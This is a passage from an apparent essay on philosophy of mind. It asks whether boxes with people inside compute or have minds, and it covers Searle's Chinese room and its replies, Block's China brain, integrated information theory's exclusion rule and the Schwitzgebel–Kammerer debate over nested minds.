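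The clerk in the adder box might do something similar. After a few weeks of crosses and circles, the clerk could realise that the marks stand for numbers, stop reading the page and start adding in the ordinary way. The lamps would look the same, but the third box would have turned into the fourth. Turing noted that real human computers remember their instructions instead of looking them up. The change wouldn't matter to someone who needs only the sum, but it would matter to anyone who says that the box adds binary numbers column by column, and they would have to rely on the clerk to tell them about it.

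A clerk who lights the lamps for 6 as a joke has also stopped carrying out the procedure. The box seems to stop computing the sum at that moment and to start again when the clerk goes back to work. Because a person is free to stop, it's uncertain whether the box is computing at a given time, but that doesn't mean it never is.

### Where does the box end?

If the clerk goes out to lunch, the dials still turn and deliver cards, and the page of rules is still on the desk, but no lamp lights. So the answer to "Does the box compute?" may depend on whether we mean the process of working out the sum, the artefact somebody built, or the whole system with the person in place.

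| | Box of gates | Clerk's box | Fourth box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process: is someone or something carrying out an algorithm? | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the person adds |
| Artefact: does it give sums with nobody inside? | Yes | No | No |
| Whole system: does it give sums? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the box of gates, all three answers are the same, so we rarely notice that there is more than one question. When a person is inside, the answers are no longer all the same.

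This reveals a weakness in the argument from the hidden person. The claim that the boxes behave alike is true only if "the box" includes the clerk, because the clerk's box does nothing without the clerk. The claim that the clerk's box isn't a computing device is most convincing if "the box" means only the artefact, a cupboard with some dials and lamps on it. If "the box" means the same thing in both claims, at least one of them is doubtful.

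Someone could consistently hold that even the whole system isn't a computing device, but they would need a reason other than the empty cupboard. The most obvious one is that a computing device must operate automatically, but that requirement is a better definition of automatic devices than of computing devices.

A clerk seems to be part of the box while doing the box's work. The opponent might object that the clerk goes home in the evening and so can't be a part. But a laptop stops computing when its processor is removed, and we don't infer that the processor was never part of the laptop.

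Drawing the boundary can be just as hard without a person. Suppose the adder box contains only wires, which run under the street to gates in another building. The lamps still show the right sums, so the box meets the input-output definitions, although it is only a terminal. The same is true if the wires lead to a clerk. In both cases it is more accurate to say that the box and whatever is at the other end of the wires compute together.

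The input-output definitions are based on comparing what goes in with what comes out, but they don't specify how much of what lies between belongs to the device. A reasonable rule would be to include whatever produces the answers. By that rule, the clerk is part of the device during working hours. The computer behind a crowd-sourcing game would extend into every player's home and shrink whenever someone stopped playing.

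## Does a person inside change whether the box has a mind?

Two of the adder boxes contain a person, and therefore a mind. But that doesn't mean the box itself has a mind, any more than a car has one because its driver does. Whether a box has a mind is also a different question from whether it computes. Nearly everyone would say that the box of gates adds without understanding addition. Block's look-up table machine also computes without being intelligent.

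Functionalism is the theory that ties the two questions together most closely. It holds that a state's causal role makes it a mental state. Pain, for example, would be whatever state results from injury and causes worry and cries of "Ouch". If functionalism is right, anything with the right internal organisation has a mind, even if some of its parts are people.

### The man who knows no Chinese

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things, which he called "strong AI". One of his targets was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out.

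Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. He is then given two more batches, with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing others back. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and they call the symbols he hands back "answers". The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. He also answers questions in English about English stories, in the ordinary way. To the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

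The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

Searle's argument works only if the man in the room counts as a computing system, which Searle takes for granted. If the man doesn't count as one because he is a person, Searle loses his counterexample.

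Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines that do. He thinks that understanding comes from the brain's physical powers and that a program can't supply them. The man in the room has a brain with those powers, but he uses it only to match symbols by shape.

### Who is supposed to understand?

The most common reply to Searle, known as the "systems reply", is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, much as a processor is only one part of a computer.

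Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either, because everything in the system is in him.

Even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that nothing in his head does. Jack Copeland, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, points out that parts of our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve those equations ourselves.

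Searle considers the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language, and says they are not even remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding is that it gives the right answers, but the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. If they were, he says, we might have to credit the stomach with understanding too, since we can also describe it as processing information.

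Searle is right that good answers don't prove understanding. But he claims to have shown that the system doesn't understand, so his critics don't have to prove that it does. To support his claim, he needs a reason to think that any understanding in the room would have to belong to the person inside.

The virtual-mind reply holds that running a program may create a new mind, which is neither the man nor the room. The philosopher David Cole supports it by considering personal questions. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle, the man in the room. They will express memories and opinions that come from the program, and some may contradict his own.

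Cole adds a second language to show why this mind wouldn't be the room either. Suppose the same program also answers questions in Korean, but the Korean answers express different memories from the Chinese ones, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. One room can't both know Korean and not know it, so if anyone understands, there must be two minds. In the same way, one games console can run a clever character and a stupid one without being both clever and stupid.

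The three positions therefore rest on different assumptions about whose mind is in question. Searle assumes that if running the program produced any understanding, the man would have it. On the systems reply, the whole physical arrangement would have it. On the virtual-mind reply, a single arrangement can support more than one mind, or, as Chalmers puts it, "two mental systems realized within the same physical space".

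The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that someone's rule-following could produce a disembodied understanding without affecting that person's own consciousness. Cole offers a thought experiment against this view. Suppose each of his neurons were conscious and knew about the chemicals it was releasing to its neighbours. The neurons might find it just as implausible that their work produced someone who understood English. The man in the room may be no better able than a neuron to judge what his work produces.

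The virtual-mind reply shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the room contains a second mind. That removes Searle's refutation, but it isn't evidence that a second mind exists.

### A head full of people

Adding more people makes the idea of a second mind seem stranger. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. They don't learn until the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, a language they all speak.

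*Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) turned this kind of case into an argument against functionalism. Block imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Nerves from the eyes and skin switch on lights inside the head, and buttons there control the muscles. A card on the wall shows the system's current state. One man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and light 17 comes on. Every other man has a similar job, and each job corresponds to one entry in a table that describes how you would respond to any input in any state.

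In a second version, the people of China do the little men's work for an hour. Block gives a billion people two-way radios that connect them to one another and to the body, and satellites display the current state overhead. During that hour, the system would respond to its inputs as you would, and it would have done the same with inputs it didn't get.

If functionalism is true and the table is detailed enough, this system has whatever mental states you have, including pain when someone treads on its foot. Block thinks there is good reason to doubt that it feels anything.

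He considers the reply that it is no more plausible that a brain has feelings than that a headful of little men does, since a brain is just a lump of quivering grey stuff. But each of us knows of at least one brain that has feelings, and we don't know this about any headful of little men. The robot may also scream simply because someone designed it to scream as we do.

Block rejects the objection that a billion people with radios would be too slow to have a mind. We might meet intelligent creatures who lived so slowly that we could follow their conversations only with time-lapse photography, and he sees no reason to deny them minds because of their slowness.

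The number of little men required is a bigger problem. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that the table for a human mind would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them, roughly the number of patterns that a hundred million on-off switches can form. The total is so large because each man handles one combination of state and input, and combinations multiply just as the entries in Block's table of conversations do.

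If each person did the job of one neuron instead, the system would need about a hundred billion people, some twelve times the world's population. Block needs only a possible case, not a practical one, so the objection mainly weakens our confidence in his example. When we picture a billion people with radios, we aren't picturing anything like the system his argument requires, so our sense that such a system couldn't feel pain may be weak evidence.

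### Can one mind be part of another?

Functionalists could avoid Block's conclusion by ruling out minds made of other minds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already done this in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), the paper that made functionalism well known. He proposed that being in pain is a functional state of a whole organism, meaning that the organism has a certain kind of organisation and is receiving certain inputs. To rule out "swarms of bees as single pain feelers", he added the condition that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have this kind of organisation.

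Block points out that this condition is hard to state properly. If it excludes only things whose parts are *all* capable of feeling pain, it doesn't exclude the robot, because the robot's artificial body can't feel anything. If it excludes anything with even one such part, it implies that a person with a sentient parasite can't feel pain. A better version would exclude only things whose sentient parts play a crucial role in the organisation of the whole.

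Block's counterexample to this version is set in a distant part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some people are smaller than our electrons. For reasons of their own, these people build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them in huge fleets that behave exactly like oxygen, carbon and the other elements. You arrive, notice nothing odd, and set up a colony. You breathe the air and eat the plants, and because bodies constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, after a few years you are made mostly of inhabited ships.

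The crews play a crucial role in everything your body does, so even the improved condition implies that you can no longer feel pain. Block thinks this is clearly wrong, because your nerves work as they always did. He concludes that we doubt the robot because of how the minds among its parts contribute to the whole, not merely because they are there. The crews change only the fine physical detail underlying your brain's workings, whereas the little men replace those workings with something quite different.

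If he is right, finding a person inside a box is not enough to show that the box has no mind of its own. We would also need to know what the person does there.

### Only the most integrated system counts

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, has a more systematic ban. Unlike functionalism, it ties consciousness to a system's physical power to affect itself. Integrated information, or φ, measures how far this power belongs to the system as a whole. It is the amount lost when the system is divided where this makes the least difference.

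Many overlapping systems can have some integrated information. The exclusion rule states that only the one with the most is conscious. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, illustrate this with three simple units, A, B and C:

| System | Integrated information |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0.06 |
| A and B | 0.17 |
| A, B and C | 0.13 |

Here the pair counts, but A alone and the trio do not. *System Integrated Information* (2022) shows that the rule also excludes systems that only partly overlap with the one that counts.

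The rule was added later. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) explains that early versions of the theory allowed conscious systems to overlap. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) states the current rule strictly, requiring a system to score higher than every other system that overlaps with it. Two overlapping systems with equal scores would therefore both fail.

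Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, give two reasons for the rule. The first is that every experience has definite borders. You see the room in front of you, not just its left half, and you don't see the wall behind you. The second is that if a neuron contributed to several overlapping minds, we would count its effect more than once.

When two people talk, they affect each other, so the pair has some integrated information. But each brain has far more, so there are two experiences and no third one belonging to the pair. By the same reasoning, the clerk's box would contain a conscious clerk but have no consciousness of its own. The box of gates has none either, because its signals only travel forwards, from the dials to the lamps, and the theory gives such a system a score of zero. Tononi and Koch say that a large enough network of this type could match a person's responses, at least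 within a time limit, and feel nothing. On this theory, then, a box's input-output behaviour can't settle whether it is conscious.

Under the exclusion rule, unlike Putnam's condition, the larger system is sometimes the conscious one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the electorate becomes more integrated than any single human brain. Under the exclusion rule, every voter would then lose consciousness. The arrival of a single postal vote would trigger this loss, although nothing in the voters' own brains or behaviour need change at that moment.

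Tononi and Koch accept sudden changes of this sort. They predict that if we gradually weakened the 200 million fibres between the two halves of a brain, one mind would at some point abruptly become two. But in that case something is happening to the brain itself, and it is much harder to believe that I could lose consciousness because of what other people have sent by post.

### Is a ban on nested minds arbitrary?

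Schwitzgebel argues that if consciousness depends only on physical organisation, the United States is probably conscious. The country takes in information, defends itself, monitors its own activities and negotiates with other countries, and he thinks it does all this at least as cleverly as a rabbit. A principle that conscious things can't contain other conscious things would block the argument, but he sees no good reason to accept one and complains that Putnam simply stipulated his version.

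He also describes imaginary creatures called Antarean antheads, which look like woolly mammoths and act like people but take about ten times as long to think. Their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. If we got to know them, it would seem unfair to deny that they were conscious just because the insects might be conscious too.

François Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, replies with a more limited ban. Suppose a whole has the kind of organisation that would normally make it conscious. According to Kammerer, it still isn't conscious if two conditions hold:

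- Some part has a job that requires it to have conscious thoughts about the whole.
- Without parts doing jobs of that kind, the whole would no longer have the organisation that normally produces consciousness.

The United States meets both conditions, because its citizens vote, enlist and make laws with the country in mind, and it couldn't act as it does if they didn't know it existed. The antheads don't meet them, because an insect can do its work without thinking about the anthead, and an ordinary neuron could replace the insect.

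The table shows whether each principle allows the whole to have a mind of its own. For Putnam, it uses the strict reading, under which no part may be able to feel pain, and treats the antheads' insects as able to feel pain.

| | Putnam's condition | Exclusion rule | Kammerer's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | No | Not if the man's brain is more integrated | Yes |
| Body made of inhabited ships | No | Only if it is more integrated than any crew member | Yes |
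| Anthead | No | Only if it is more integrated than any insect | Yes |
| United States | No | Not while its citizens' brains are more integrated | No |

The Chinese room gets a "yes", perhaps surprisingly, because Kammerer's first condition doesn't seem to hold there. The man can match shapes by a rule without having any thoughts about a Chinese speaker. The condition doesn't seem to hold for Block's little men either, since they need to watch only a card and a light.

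Kammerer defends his principle by appealing to simplicity. We shouldn't credit something with a mind if other minds already explain what it does, which is why nobody thinks a puppet is conscious when a person is moving it.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, agrees that this has some appeal, since a car and its driver don't seem to form a second conscious being. But he doubts that simplicity supports the principle. We could in theory explain a person's behaviour by describing their cells, but we don't conclude that the person has no mind. Sometimes it is also simpler to explain what a group does as a whole. For example, saying that an army landed at a certain beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital is much shorter than describing the motives of every general, sergeant and private.

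His other main objection concerns the word "requires". In his example, Leo belongs to a conscious group and looks after the video feeds that let it see part of an ocean trench. On Monday he doesn't know that the group mind exists. On Tuesday he finds out and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but keeps going because he doesn't want the group to lose its sight. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs that reason to continue.

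On Wednesday, Leo's job arguably requires him to think about the group, so the group would stop seeing the trench that day and start again on Thursday. Yet the feeds and everything the group does stay the same all week. Kammerer could reply that the job doesn't require such thoughts, since Leo managed without them on Monday. But Schwitzgebel argues that if we are that strict, hardly any job will require conscious thoughts, and the ban may no longer exclude even the United States.

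This is a serious problem for Kammerer's principle as a law about which things are conscious, but the point about the puppet is more convincing as advice about evidence. Once we know about the puppeteer, the puppet's behaviour gives us no reason to think it has a mind. Searle reasons similarly about a robot with a man inside. The man follows rules for handling symbols, without knowing that they come from the robot's camera and drive its limbs. Once we knew about the man, Searle says, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

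Schlumberger was the Turk's puppeteer. He chose its moves, so his mind explains its play. Searle's man is not much like a puppeteer, because his thoughts as he matches Chinese symbols don't explain why the answers mention a particular breakfast. The explanation lies in the program, and perhaps in whoever wrote it. So finding a person in the box is strong evidence against a second mind when that person decides what the box does, and much weaker evidence when they are following rules they don't understand.

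### Who is harmed?

In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Davis described a giant robot whose inner workings are telephone lines and offices full of staff. If functionalism is true and the staff do the right things, the robot is in pain, even if the staff are cheerful. In Daniel Dennett's summary, the robot's pain is "as real as our own".

If so, someone who kicks the robot harms the robot and not the staff. If Searle is right about programs, the same kick harms nobody. Harm can also affect the staff alone. A clerk with toothache suffers, but the robot has no reason to act differently as long as the work gets done. Block makes a similar point about the people of China. Only signals in the artificial body count as inputs to the system, so a flood that hurts people in one province may interfere with the system's workings, but the system doesn't perceive it. A fire in the robot's head might harm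 both, by burning the staff and setting off the robot's pain signals.

The exclusion rule would make this kind of double harm impossible, at least where the two subjects overlap. As long as each clerk's brain is more integrated than the robot, only the clerks can suffer. Without the rule, we might have to count the robot as a victim as well as the clerks, and we couldn't find out whether it suffers by asking them.

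Their interests could also conflict. Suppose the man in the Chinese room wants to go home for good. If running the program has created a second mind, his leaving might end it. The Chinese speaker might even beg him to stay, in a message he would copy out but couldn't read. We can be sure that the man has a mind and wants to leave, but not that the second mind exists. We also don't normally lock people up for life to keep someone else alive. Still, the possibility of a second mind might be a reason to look for a volunteer to take over the rule book, because the Chinese speaker's memories are in the program and the papers, and would remain there after the man left.
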